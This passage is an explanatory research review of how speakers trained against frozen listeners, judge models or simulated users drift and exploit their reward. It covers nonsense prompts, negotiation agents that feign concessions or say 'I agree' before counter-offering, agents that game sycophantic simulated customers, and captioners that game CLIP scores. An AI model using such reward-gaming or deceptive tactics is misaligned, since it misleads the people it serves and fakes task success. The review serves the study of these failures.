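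A better test is to train a new speaker with the ensemble, which gives it a chance to find strings that fool all the listeners at once. Wang and colleagues did this with 10, 20 and 30 listeners. As the ensemble grew, the gap between the speaker's success with the training listeners and with held-out listeners closed. Increasing the number of dropout readings had no such effect. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because only the method that corrected the overconfidence helped the speaker.

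The repair was partial. With 30 listeners, about 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the shapes vocabulary, up from 1%, and this share varied a lot between runs. The measure also counts "red green shape" as perfect even if the target is only red. The messages were roughly on topic, but many repeated the same words, and they were still not English.

A second measure leads to a similar conclusion. Wang and colleagues measured how far the messages were from the true captions using GloVe, which gives each word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The average distance was 13.0 after training with one listener, 10.4 after training with 30, and 9.2 for the speaker with only 15 words. These figures varied by about 2 to 4 between messages or runs, so the ranges overlap. Repeated words can distort the total, so the researchers also compared only the first word of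 each message. That distance was almost the same with one listener (8.7) as with 30 (8.5).

On new games, Wang and colleagues' large-vocabulary speaker scored 58 points lower with held-out listeners than with its own. The frozen listener in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game overestimated people's success by a much smaller margin. Overconfidence may explain both gaps, but the speakers in the picture game could already write captions, so training gave them less incentive to produce strings that no caption contains.

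### Two frozen listeners and the wrong colour

A speaker can also exploit a frozen listener with ordinary English words that do not fit the picture. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) trained a speaker with two frozen listeners and rewarded it for messages that one understood and the other did not. They took the idea from the board game Dixit, in which a player scores by describing a picture so that some, but not all, of the other players recognise it.

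Both listeners were copies of the same pretrained model, which scores how well a caption matches an image. In each round they chose among four pictures, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The first listener saw the pictures unaltered, while the second saw them cropped, blurred or in greyscale. The speaker's reward was 1 if only the first listener was right, −1 if only the second was, and 0 otherwise. If the second listener saw no colour, for instance, the best message was "yellow" rather than "jacket".

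Training changed only a small component between the speaker's image network and its frozen language model. This probably explains why the captions stayed close to normal English, as measured by an independent language model. But the words did not always fit the pictures. In the game with grey pictures, the speaker quickly switched from naming objects to naming colours, many of which were not in the image, and both listeners became less accurate. Over roughly the next 22,500 training steps, the speaker learned to match the colour to the picture, and the first listener's accuracy rose again while the second's stayed at chance.

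The frozen listener that could see colour seems to have made this correction possible. A speaker that says "red" for every target cannot lead any listener to the right picture more often than chance, because the message contains no information about the target. The correction disappeared when Singh and colleagues removed the other pictures and made the reward the difference between the two listeners' match scores for the target alone. The speaker then learned to name the same colour for every image. This earned more reward than the original captions did, presumably because a colour word lowers the match with a grey picture more than the match with a coloured one.

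Messages could become less useful even when they named the right colours. With everyday photographs, the speaker replaced captions such as a description of a person in front of a bicycle with "red and white", which fitted the photographs but left both listeners much less accurate than at the start. The speaker's reward still rose, because the gap between the two listeners had grown from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points. This drift came from rewarding the gap rather than clarity, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary games with a single frozen listener. The early stage with the wrong colours is more relevant, since it shows that a speaker can use real words falsely for thousands of steps although its listeners never change.

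### Prompts that work as nonsense

The listeners in these experiments were image models with narrow training. Research on prompts suggests that a large language model is not a safer judge of English, even though it was trained on a vast amount of text. A prompt is text added before or around an input to steer a language model, and researchers can train a program to write it. The program is then the speaker, the language model is a frozen listener, and the reward is how well the model does the task.

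*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning in this way. In one task, the frozen model read a review, followed by the prompt and a gap, and filled the gap with a word such as "great" or "terrible". The prompt was two or five tokens long and was the same for every review. The speaker chose its tokens one at a time and received a reward based on how much more probable the right word was than the wrong one under the frozen model. Across seven sets of texts, the frozen model averaged 75.8% accuracy with the five-token prompts, compared with 68.6% with a human-written prompt.

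Many of the best prompts were gibberish. In another task, the model had to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa, and one learned prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". To see what the gibberish contributed, Deng and colleagues trained a second speaker that could choose only fluent continuations. This restriction lowered the prompts' perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, from about 254,000 to 82. The fluent prompts, one of which was "I love my life (", worked much less well, and the score for preserving the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

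The reward from a frozen language model does not by itself favour fluent language, and in this case fluency lowered the reward. This was not a problem for the researchers, because the prompts were not meant for people to read. But a speaker that writes for people and learns from the same kind of reward would have the same incentive to write less fluently. *RLPrompt* also had to guard against a simpler exploit, in which a speaker finds a prompt that makes the frozen model confidently give every input the same label. Such a prompt earns a high reward on all the examples with that label. To discourage this, the researchers gave much larger rewards for correct answers than for mere changes in probability.

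The frozen models were small by today's standards (the largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters), but later work has found similar behaviour in newer models. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that ordinary worked examples still gave results close to the best available methods after words were deleted until the text was incoherent. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompts for a separate model, so learning speakers are still being paired with fixed listeners.

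Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, looked at what such strings are made of. They took an ordinary prompt and searched for a different string that made the model continue in nearly the same way. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search returned a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". They ran the search on 17 openly available models and one small model of their own.

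For the two models whose training text the researchers had, the optimised strings used rarer tokens than the ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned too little about these tokens, which would give the search a stronger signal to follow. The case of "plim" is similar. A large language model has probably seen every token in its vocabulary, but some so rarely that it interprets them partly by accident.

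Melamed and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it could tell optimised strings from ordinary prompts with high accuracy even when it used only a few features. Yet the models' outputs were similar for both, so a listener can contain evidence that a message is abnormal and still respond as if it were normal. A developer might use such a classifier to withhold the reward from strange messages, but the speaker could then learn to evade the classifier too. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which simulated users exploited a model that had been trained only once to tell them from real users, and ended up less natural.

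### Does the nonsense work on other models?

Nonsense messages from Wang and colleagues' speaker failed with every held-out listener, but the nonsense prompts often worked on models that weren't used to choose them. When Deng and colleagues moved two-token prompts between models, a prompt learned with the middle-sized RoBERTa model scored 88.2% on that model and 89.9% on the large version. Prompts also worked across model families with different designs. They transferred less well from larger to smaller models, and a prompt learned with the large RoBERTa fell from 90.7% to 76.8% on the smallest. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) also finds that unnatural strings often transfer between large language models.

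The difference probably comes from what the listeners had learned. The listeners in the shapes game had never seen most of the tokens, so each one's reading of them was arbitrary. Language models are trained on large, overlapping collections of text, so they may share associations with rare strings that people lack. If so, a held-out language model is a weak test for nonsense. It can show that a message is not private to one listener, but the message may still mean nothing to a person. The two-word descriptions that Wright and Suhr's speaker learned are a milder example, since a held-out model did about as well with them as before but people did worse.

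Readable prompts can also depend on one listener. Several studies from 2026 chose prompts for one model and then gave the same text to others:

- *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar, after trying about a hundred candidates per model. The prompt chosen for the model Qwen3-8B raised its score from 50.7 to 52.3. The prompt chosen for Google's Gemini lowered the same model's score to 23.6, because it then missed many errors. Other transfers in the study went well.
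- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts between models on 400 questions about whether one text follows from another, and accuracy changed by −1.4% on average. Most transfers had no effect or did harm.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 transfers between models that solved chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

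How well a prompt transfers between models seems to depend partly on how much it leaves out. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in a prompt down to the least that one model needed, then tested the shortened prompt on five others. Prompts shortened for gemma-2-9b-it transferred almost perfectly, with an average score of 96.7%. When a model needed very little, its short prompt tended to fail on the others because it relied on that model's own expectations to supply the rest. The telegraphic summaries that Stöpler and colleagues' speaker wrote under a length penalty carry the same risk, since a message just long enough for one frozen listener may be too short for a reader with different expectations.

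### A negotiator that beats its partner but not people

None of this would happen if the speaker could send only clear English sentences that the listener understood correctly. But a conversation partner also decides what to do next, and a speaker can exploit these decisions without changing what any word means.

Lewis and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017 with their negotiation agents. Two sides had to divide five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items that added up to 10 points. After talking, each side recorded what it thought they had agreed, and both scored zero if the records differed or there was no deal.

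After the imitation stage, the researchers froze one copy of the model as the partner and trained another by reinforcement learning, with the points it won as the reward. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one update on the human dialogues, which kept the speaker's language close to the way people write. They also tried a method that needs no further training, in which the model drafts ten possible messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation after each one, and sends the message with the highest average score.

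The table shows each negotiator's average points, then its opponent's, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Negotiations without a deal count as zero.

| Negotiator | Points against the frozen model | Deals with the frozen model | Points against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
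| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with look-ahead | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The speaker trained with reinforcement learning beat its frozen partner 7.1 to 4.2 but lost to people 4.3 to 5.0. It also scored slightly less against people than the model that had only imitated them, though this difference is small enough to be chance. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 6.4 points, slightly more than the imitation model's 6.2, but it reached fewer deals. If people had agreed with it as often as with the imitation model, it would have averaged about 4.9 points.

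The more a negotiator relied on the frozen model, in training or in look-ahead, the more often it reached a deal with that model and the less often it reached one with people. The version that used the model for both was the only one to outscore its human opponents, by 4.6 to 4.2. But the two sides' combined score was 8.8, compared with 10.5 for the imitation model, because many of its negotiations failed. Against the frozen model, the combined score had risen from 10.9 to 12.5, so the speaker appeared from its training results to be making better deals for both sides.

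Lewis and colleagues found that their reward-driven models often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked better against the frozen model than against people, who often preferred no deal and no points to giving in. An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose a negotiator can accept a split worth 5 points or spend up to five turns demanding one worth 8. If the frozen partner gives in with probability 0.3 at each turn and never leaves, it will have given in 83% of the time by the fifth turn. The demand is then worth about 6.7 points, so the speaker learns to insist. If a person gives in with probability 0.2 at each turn and walks away with probability 0.2, the demand succeeds only 46% of the time and is worth about 3.7 points, so the speaker would do better to take the 5.

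The frozen model behaved this way because it had learned from human dialogues, four-fifths of which ended in a deal. People in those dialogues had rarely faced an opponent that simply repeated itself, so the model had few examples of how people respond to one. The reward then led the speaker into this kind of conversation.

The models also learned to begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, and the other side rarely went on bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up this pattern and used it to make their own offers more likely to succeed. Human partners found this frustrating because they read the rest of the sentence and saw that there was no agreement. This is close to pragmatic drift, because the frozen partner, unlike a human reader, takes "I agree"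 as a sign that the bargaining is over even when a counter-offer follows.

Another tactic, which also worked on people, was to ask for items that were worth nothing to the speaker and later give them up as if conceding something. In one conversation with a person, the speaker first asked for everything but the ball, although the books had no value to it, then gave up the books and kept the hats for a full 10 points. This involves no language drift, because a claim to want the books can mislead a person only if the words keep their ordinary meaning. Freezing the partner does not prevent such messages, because the reward depends on points, not honesty.

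The language changed little. The vast majority of the new sentences the researchers examined were fluent, and human messages became only slightly less predictable to the model after reinforcement learning, with perplexity rising from 5.5 to 5.9. Lewis and colleagues note that even this small change may reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse English. A developer who checked only for garbled text would have found almost nothing wrong, even though the negotiator drove away a third of its human partners.

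### Agents that exploit simulated users

Agents trained with much larger language models as simulated users show the same pattern. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (*LOGIGEN*, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on customer-service tasks, such as handling retail orders, in which it talked to a simulated customer and changed records in a database. The reward depended on whether the database moved towards the correct state, so the agent could not earn it just by pleasing the customer. But the agent relied on the customer for information and decisions, and a customer that gives extra hints in response to certain phrases makes the task easier.

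The customer was a fixed copy of DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers ran at two temperatures. At 0.1 it gave almost the same reply each time in the same situation, and at 1.0 its replies varied more. The agent trained with the more predictable customer learned faster and earned more reward. During training, the researchers tested both agents with the same customer model and with a different one, GPT-4.1.

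The agent trained at temperature 0.1 kept its high score with the familiar customer throughout. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score in the retail tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 and then fell sharply. GPT-4.1 had not changed, so the agent must have lost some ability it had before. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it had specialised in the phrasing of its training customer. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

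More random replies helped here, although dropout had not helped in the shapes game. Both results make sense if the exploits differed. Dropout left the listener's misreading of a nonsense string intact, whereas a tactic that depends on one exact reply fails when the reply varies. A higher temperature would presumably help less against a weakness that appears in all of the customer's replies, such as giving in to repeated demands. The result also comes from a single comparison, in which the agent skipped the usual imitation stage and learned from only part of the training data. GPT-4.1 was itself a simulated customer, so the study does not measure how either agent would do with real people.

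A common weakness of this kind is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the other side even when it is wrong. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can learn to win a simulated user's approval instead of completing the task. If a sycophantic simulated customer accepts a wrong refund amount, the agent learns that it doesn't need to check the amount.

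Similar tactics appear when the frozen partner only scores the messages. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to write the next turn of a human conversation, using a small frozen language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the judge. The trained model learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word, confirm details that nobody had questioned, and put several alternative replies in brackets so that one of them might fit. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared. All of the tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was not used in training.

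Unlike nonsense prompts, these replies consist of ordinary sentences, so most would pass a fluency test. Training with a frozen partner does not always lead to tactics that fail with other partners. Agents trained with Phan and colleagues' frozen simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user on all nine user models that neither group had met in training.

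## How does tying messages to images hold their meaning in place?

A photograph stays the same when the speaker and listener change how they use words. If a separately trained model scores how well each message fits the photograph, the speaker loses reward when a word drifts from its usual meaning, even if the listener has learned the new meaning. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2019 with two translation models. Scoring messages against pictures improved the speaker's English, but scoring them for fluency improved it far more. With both scores, the speaker's English was still somewhat worse than before the reward training.

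### A translation game with English in the middle

The speaker translates a French sentence into an English message $m$, and the listener translates the message into German. The speaker's reward is

$$R = \log p_L(g \mid m),$$

the log of the probability that the listener gives to the correct German sentence $g$. The speaker learns through policy-gradient updates, while the listener learns to produce the correct German from whatever English it receives, so this is co-training.

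Both models were small recurrent networks first trained to translate using transcripts of TED talks. The game instead used photo captions from the dataset introduced in *Multi30K* (Elliott, Frank and colleagues, 2016), which has about 30,000 photographs. In the version used for the game, each photograph had matching captions in English, French and German. Neither model saw the English captions during the game. The researchers used them to measure how far the speaker's English had drifted, which is harder in games that have no correct message to compare with.

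Lee and colleagues also had to cap each English message at the length of the French sentence. The reward included no incentive to end a sentence, so the speaker tended to repeat the same word.

### Counting shared words with BLEU

The study measured both languages with BLEU, a standard score that compares a machine's translation with a person's by counting the runs of words they share. Let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word runs in the machine's translation that also occur in the person's, counting each run no more often than the person used it. With $c$ the length of the machine's translation and $r$ the length of the person's,

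$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The middle factor lowers the score of translations that are too short.

One of the human captions was "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". A speaker trained with both extra scores wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". Ignoring the full stop, 10 of its 11 words appear in the human caption, as do 7 of its 10 two-word sequences, 4 of its 9 three-word sequences and 1 of its 8 four-word sequences. That gives a BLEU score of about 40. Most readers would accept the translation, so a translation can score far below 100 and still be good English.

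After training on the listener's success alone, the speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then "table" five more times. No four-word run matches, so the score, which is a product, is zero. Single sentences often score zero this way, so researchers count the runs over an entire test set.

BLEU penalizes harmless and harmful word changes alike. If the human caption has "child", then "toddler" and "punk" count equally as misses. A fall in English BLEU can therefore come from real drift, harmless rewording, or both, and the study's examples and word counts help to separate them.

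### Three scores in one reward

With both optional scores, the speaker's reward is

$$R = \log p_L(g \mid m) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(i \mid m),$$

where $i$ is the photograph and the two weights $\beta$ set how much each extra score counts. The researchers trained speakers with neither score, with one, and with both.

The listener's score, $\log p_L(g \mid m)$, measures the outcome, so a speaker that calls a child a "punk" earns full reward if the listener writes the German word for child.

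The fluency score, $\log p_{LM}(m)$, adds up the log probability of each word given the words before it, using a language model trained on ordinary English. The language model receives neither the French sentence nor the photograph, so the score can't measure whether the message matches either one. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker that has to convey two elephants and a lion. The sentence "democracy is a political system" is fluent English, and a listener trained with the speaker could learn to interpret it as the animals.

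The picture score, $\log p_G(i \mid m)$, is a message check because it measures how well the message itself fits an image. A sentence about democracy does not fit a photograph of elephants, however the listener interprets it. The model that computes the score stays fixed during the game.

An outcome check and a message check can give conflicting results even when no word's meaning has drifted. The professionals who translated the captions into German did not see the photographs. In one example from Elliott and colleagues, the caption describes a girl "gliding" down the street, and the translator used a German verb for floating, but the photograph shows her on skates. A speaker that wrote "floating" would probably make that German sentence more likely, while the picture score would be higher for "skating".

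The picture score came from a retriever, a model that finds the photograph a caption belongs to. Its design is from Faghri, Fleet and colleagues (2017), in *VSE++*. Like the listener in White and colleagues' games, the retriever compares a photograph and a sentence through a dot product, written $s(i, m)$ here. In training, it minimises

$$\max_{m'} \left[\alpha + s(i,m') - s(i,m)\right]_+ + \max_{i'} \left[\alpha + s(i',m) - s(i,m)\right]_+$$

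for each matching pair, where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The most similar wrong sentence $m'$ and the most similar wrong photograph $i'$ must both score lower than the true match by a margin $\alpha$.

The ranking loss trains the retriever to rank photographs, not to estimate probabilities. Lee and colleagues write the picture score as a log probability, but they also describe it as the retriever's ranking loss. In that form, the score stops improving once the message separates its photograph from the others by a set margin. The message "a man" may be enough if the other photographs show a dog and a kitchen.

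The retriever is also far from perfect. When Faghri and colleagues trained one with a similar image network on about 113,000 photographs, it ranked the right photograph first among 1,000 for 43.6% of human captions. The translation game's retriever learned from far fewer photographs and had a smaller text network, so it was probably weaker.

### The two-word game with a picture score

In the circle-and-square game, a co-trained speaker moves towards English only if $q$, the probability that the listener takes a word in its English sense, is above one half.

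Now add a picture score with weight $\beta$, from a fixed model that gives the right shape a probability of 0.9 when it reads the English word and 0.1 when it reads the other one. When the target is the circle, "circle" earns $\log q + \beta \log 0.9$ and "square" earns $\log(1-q) + \beta \log 0.1$. The speaker moves towards English if

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > 9^{-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this holds whenever $q$ is above 0.1. The speaker goes back to the English word even when the listener misreads it up to nine times in ten, and the listener then follows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.45, which is hardly better than with no picture score.

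The calculation also suggests that the score works best when used from the start of training. If the pair has already settled on the swapped code, so that $q$ is 0.02, the score needs a weight of about 1.8 to reverse the swap. But a large weight also makes the speaker learn more from the retriever's mistakes.

### What happened to the English

Before the game, the speaker's English scored 27.18 and the pair's German scored 16.30. The table gives the scores after training, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation for English after the ± sign. WikiText contains Wikipedia text, and MS COCO and Flickr30k contain photo captions.

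| Training text for the fluency score | English without picture score | English with picture score | German without picture score | German with picture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fluency score | 12.38 ± 0.67 | 14.20 ± 1.58 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| WikiText | 21.63 ± 1.25 | 23.65 ± 1.91 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO | 25.05 ± 1.40 | 26.24 ± 0.28 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k | 24.85 ± 1.14 | 25.99 ± 1.62 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
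| All three | 23.60 ± 1.05 | 24.75 ± 0.40 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

Training on the listener's success alone raised the German by about 8 points and cost the English almost 15.

Most of the improvement came from the fluency score, which was learned from WikiText and raised the English BLEU score from 12.38 to 21.63. Adding the picture score raised it by another 2 points, but without the fluency score, the picture score only brought it to 14.20. The retriever matches content, so a jumbled message that mentions a man, a jacket and a table may still fit the photograph well. BLEU counts runs of words, so it penalises jumbled word order heavily. The picture score targets semantic drift, but much of the damage here was structural.

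### "Punk" and the missing adjectives

The swap of "punk" for "child" comes from a speaker trained without either extra score. In 35 development captions where the human English had "child", this speaker used "punk" 15 times, although nothing in the training data connected the two words. For one photograph, it sent "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener's German matched the human translation word for word. Such swaps also occurred, less often, with the fluency score alone. Lee and colleagues found none in the speaker trained with both scores.

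To see which kinds of words survived, the researchers also counted how often the speaker produced the words of each kind that appeared in the human translations.

| Kind of word | Listener's success only | With fluency score | With fluency and picture scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Articles and other determiners | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
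| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The fluency score brought back the small grammatical words but did almost nothing for nouns and verbs, and it made the speaker drop adjectives. This makes sense because every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, and removing an adjective usually doesn't harm the grammar. In the caption about the old man, the speaker with only the fluency score left out "black", and the colour was missing from the listener's German too. With the picture score, adjectives returned to their earlier level and verbs rose by 8 points.

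These counts are the best evidence that the pictures preserved meaning, because they separate content from grammar. They come from the TED talks, which have no photographs, so the benefit seems to extend beyond the captions used in the game. But the study doesn't report counts for the speaker before the game, so we can't tell how much vocabulary even the best version had lost.

Speakers could also exploit the fluency score. Those trained with it alone used far too many quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions. Their vocabulary on the development captions also shrank, from 2,867 different tokens before the game to 2,438. Adding the picture score brought back only about a hundred of the lost tokens.

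### Is the gain from pictures real?

The picture score added 2.0 points when the fluency score came from a language model trained on WikiText, but about 1.2 points when that model was trained on photo captions. A model trained on captions has already learned what people tend to say about photographs, so its fluency score may provide some of the same guidance as the picture score.

With only three runs for each version, even the gain of 2.0 points is uncertain. Its standard error is

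$$\sqrt{\frac{1.25^2}{3} + \frac{1.91^2}{3}} \approx 1.3,$$

so chance could account for it. Lee and colleagues report a statistical test in which the versions with and without pictures differed significantly for every fluency score. The test compared the two versions sentence by sentence, using one run of each. It shows that those two trained speakers differ, but not that training again would give the same result.

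The five comparisons in the table are more convincing together. The English improved in all of them, by an average of about 1.5 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of this average is about 0.5. The pictures therefore probably helped, but they recovered only about a tenth of the 15 points lost.

No version got back to 27.18, a modest target because the speaker had learned from talks and had not yet adapted to captions. The closest reached 26.24. The researchers stopped each run when its German was best, regardless of its English, which may have made the drift look worse.

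### A retriever trained on the game's own photographs

The translators never saw the English captions, but the retriever very probably did. Lee and colleagues trained it on Flickr30k, which has five English captions for each photograph. The game's dataset extends Flickr30k, and the English reference sentence for BLEU is one of those five captions.

The two collections also seem to share the same division into training and test photographs. *Doubly-Attentive Decoder for Multi-modal Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives 29,000 training photographs for the translated captions, and Flickr30k's 145,000 training captions, at five per photograph, cover the same number. The retriever had therefore probably learned how people describe in English the same photographs it later used to judge the speaker.

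This may make the check look stronger than it would be elsewhere. A retriever is usually more accurate on photographs it has learned from, and Faghri and colleagues saw one of their retrievers overfit on Flickr30k, perhaps because the collection is small. On new photographs without English captions, the retriever would be a weaker check. The test scores are less affected, since the speaker works only from the French sentence during testing.

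The language model used to score fluency helped no more when trained on Flickr30k, which includes the game's own captions, than when trained on MS COCO (24.85 against 25.05). This is some evidence that its benefit did not depend on training on those captions. Nobody made the same comparison for the retriever by training it on other photographs.

### What does it cost to fix one translator?

The researchers froze neither the speaker nor the listener when they tested the pictures, so the study cannot show how a picture score and a frozen listener would work together. In another version, they kept the speaker fixed and trained only the listener. The English could not drift, and the German score rose from 16.30 to 22.37, which was 2 points below ordinary co-training and almost 6 below the best version with both scores. A model trained to translate French directly into German reached 30.73.

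Two later studies repeated this comparison. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the game with similar networks but passed the error signal back through the listener's reading of each word. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) used larger Transformer models, the type of network behind current language models. Both studies averaged their results over five runs.

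| Study | German, speaker fixed | German, co-trained | English, speaker fixed | English, co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 22.37 | 24.51 | 27.18 | 12.38 |
| Lu and colleagues, capped length | 22.02 | 26.94 | 29.39 | 23.41 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 30.8 | 33.2 | 36.3 | 29.6 |

Holding the speaker fixed lowered German scores by 2 to 5 points in all three. The loss of English varied much more, so the 15-point loss in the original study is not typical of the game.

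Freezing the listener would probably have lowered the score more in this game. When Lu and colleagues gave their listener the human English captions before any further training, its German scored only 20.12. A frozen listener would have stayed at that level even if the speaker's English had been perfect, unless the speaker found messages that suited the listener better than good English did. The listener needed to learn about captions, and a check on the messages lets it do so while keeping the English in place.

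The extra scores did not make the German worse in any version. This seems to conflict with a recent proof in Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026). They study language models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. They prove that such a reward puts no upper limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. They cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers found that a penalty on language made its reasoning more readable but its performance worse.

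The proof concerns the highest possible reward, and the translators in the game were far below it. During short training, a fluency score can help by steering the speaker away from useless messages. The proof also defines drift broadly. It compares the whole distribution of outputs with that of human language, so a model that learns to assign very high probability to the right answer counts as drifting even if every sentence is clear. Sullivan and Koller defend this definition, but they do not claim to know how much a practical limit on drift would reduce the reward.

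### What became of the picture score

Later studies of the translation game used the retriever only for measurement and left it out of the reward. Lu and colleagues, who were testing periodic re-imitation as a remedy for drift, had a retriever pick the right photograph out of 20 from the speaker's English. It succeeded 21.9% of the time before the game and 9.7% after co-training without a length cap; guessing would give 5%. When 22 volunteers compared translations in pairs, they also preferred the original speaker's to the drifted one's, in 75% of comparisons if they could see the French sentence and in 84% if they could not.

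Most developers have instead used a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reward training. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this by far the most popular approach, and they note that nobody had used grounding in images at scale for training on human preferences. The penalty is a close relative of the fluency score. For a speaker with message probabilities $P$ and a reference model $Q$, it is

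$$KL(P \| Q) = E_P[\log P] - E_P[\log Q],$$

and reducing the second part means sending messages that the reference model finds probable, which is what the fluency score rewards. In the larger version of the game, the penalty raised the English only from 29.6 to 30.8. It shares the fluency score's blind spot if the reference model does not see what the message is about.

In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (Downey, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a speaker built from a large multilingual model described a photograph, and a listener picked it out from others. The listener learned along with the speaker, so the photographs checked only whether the listener chose correctly. A penalty tied to a fixed language model was the only constraint on the wording. When the speaker worked from an English caption, later translation improved slightly for all four languages tested, with mean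 BLEU for Nepali rising from 3.60 to 4.14. When it worked from the photograph alone, the score for Sinhala fell from 2.95 to 0.04. These figures are the best of three runs, so the small gains are weak evidence.

Later captioning systems took rewards from models that match images with text, but recent work on translation checks the message against the source sentence. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate without any human translations, using a fixed model that scores a translation against its source from −25 to 0. The language models learned to exploit this scoring model, in some languages by repeating the source sentence, which earned a perfect score.

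The researchers added two more checks. One matches words in the translation with words of similar meaning in the source, and penalises both missing and extra words. Copying the source also passes this check, because every word matches itself, so the other check identifies the translation's language and gives the minimum reward of −25 if it is wrong. With all three checks, the models translated better than the strongest earlier model of the same size across 1,414 pairs of languages.

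## What does a check against an image or the environment's state miss?

A grounding model is itself frozen, so a speaker can learn to exploit its mistakes just as it exploits those of a frozen listener. Captioning models trained on such scores have written garbled sentences and invented details. A database is more reliable than an image model about the facts it records, but an agent's statements can match every record and still mislead a customer. Even a perfect test of truth would miss a private meaning that a partner has learned to read into a true sentence.

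### Rewarding a caption for matching its photograph

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, used a grounding model as the whole reward. Their captioning model first learned from human captions, which often name only the most prominent objects in a photograph. It then trained on the score of CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with text from the web. CLIP converts the photograph $i$ and the caption $m$ into lists of numbers, $f(i)$ and $g(m)$, and the reward was

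$$2.5 \cdot \max\left(\cos(f(i), g(m)),\, 0\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. No listener took part, so this was a message check on its own.

The captions became more detailed but ungrammatical. One about an airport ended with "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The researchers measured the decline with CIDEr, which, like BLEU, counts the word sequences a caption shares with human captions, but gives rarer sequences more weight. They also tested whether a CLIP model could find each photograph from its caption.

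| Training | Similarity to human captions (CIDEr) | Right photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CLIP score | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP score and grammar score | 71.0 | 35.8% |
| Human captions | – | 29.5% |

The garbled captions worked better for CLIP than human-written ones. Like the retriever in the translation game, CLIP matches content and is largely insensitive to grammar.

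To fix the grammar, Cho and colleagues added a small classifier to CLIP's text network. They trained it to distinguish human captions from copies in which a program had repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words, and made its score part of the reward. This removed most of the repetition. But the classifier was trained on only these kinds of errors, and it does not take the photograph as input. One of the resulting captions describes airplanes "parked on a wet airport terminal", which is grammatical but puts the planes on a building.

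Ten annotators then compared captions for 50 photographs. They preferred the repaired captions in 49.0% of comparisons and the captions from imitation in 41.8%. With 500 comparisons, that difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. The annotators did not see any captions from a model trained on the CLIP score alone.

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, avoided this collapse with a similar model. They used a frozen CLIP model, in effect a frozen listener in a referential game, to match each caption against the target and 99 other photographs. The reward was the log of the probability CLIP gave the target. They also updated the captioner in very small steps, which may have protected its grammar. On MS COCO, its CIDEr score fell only from 108.6 to 105.4.

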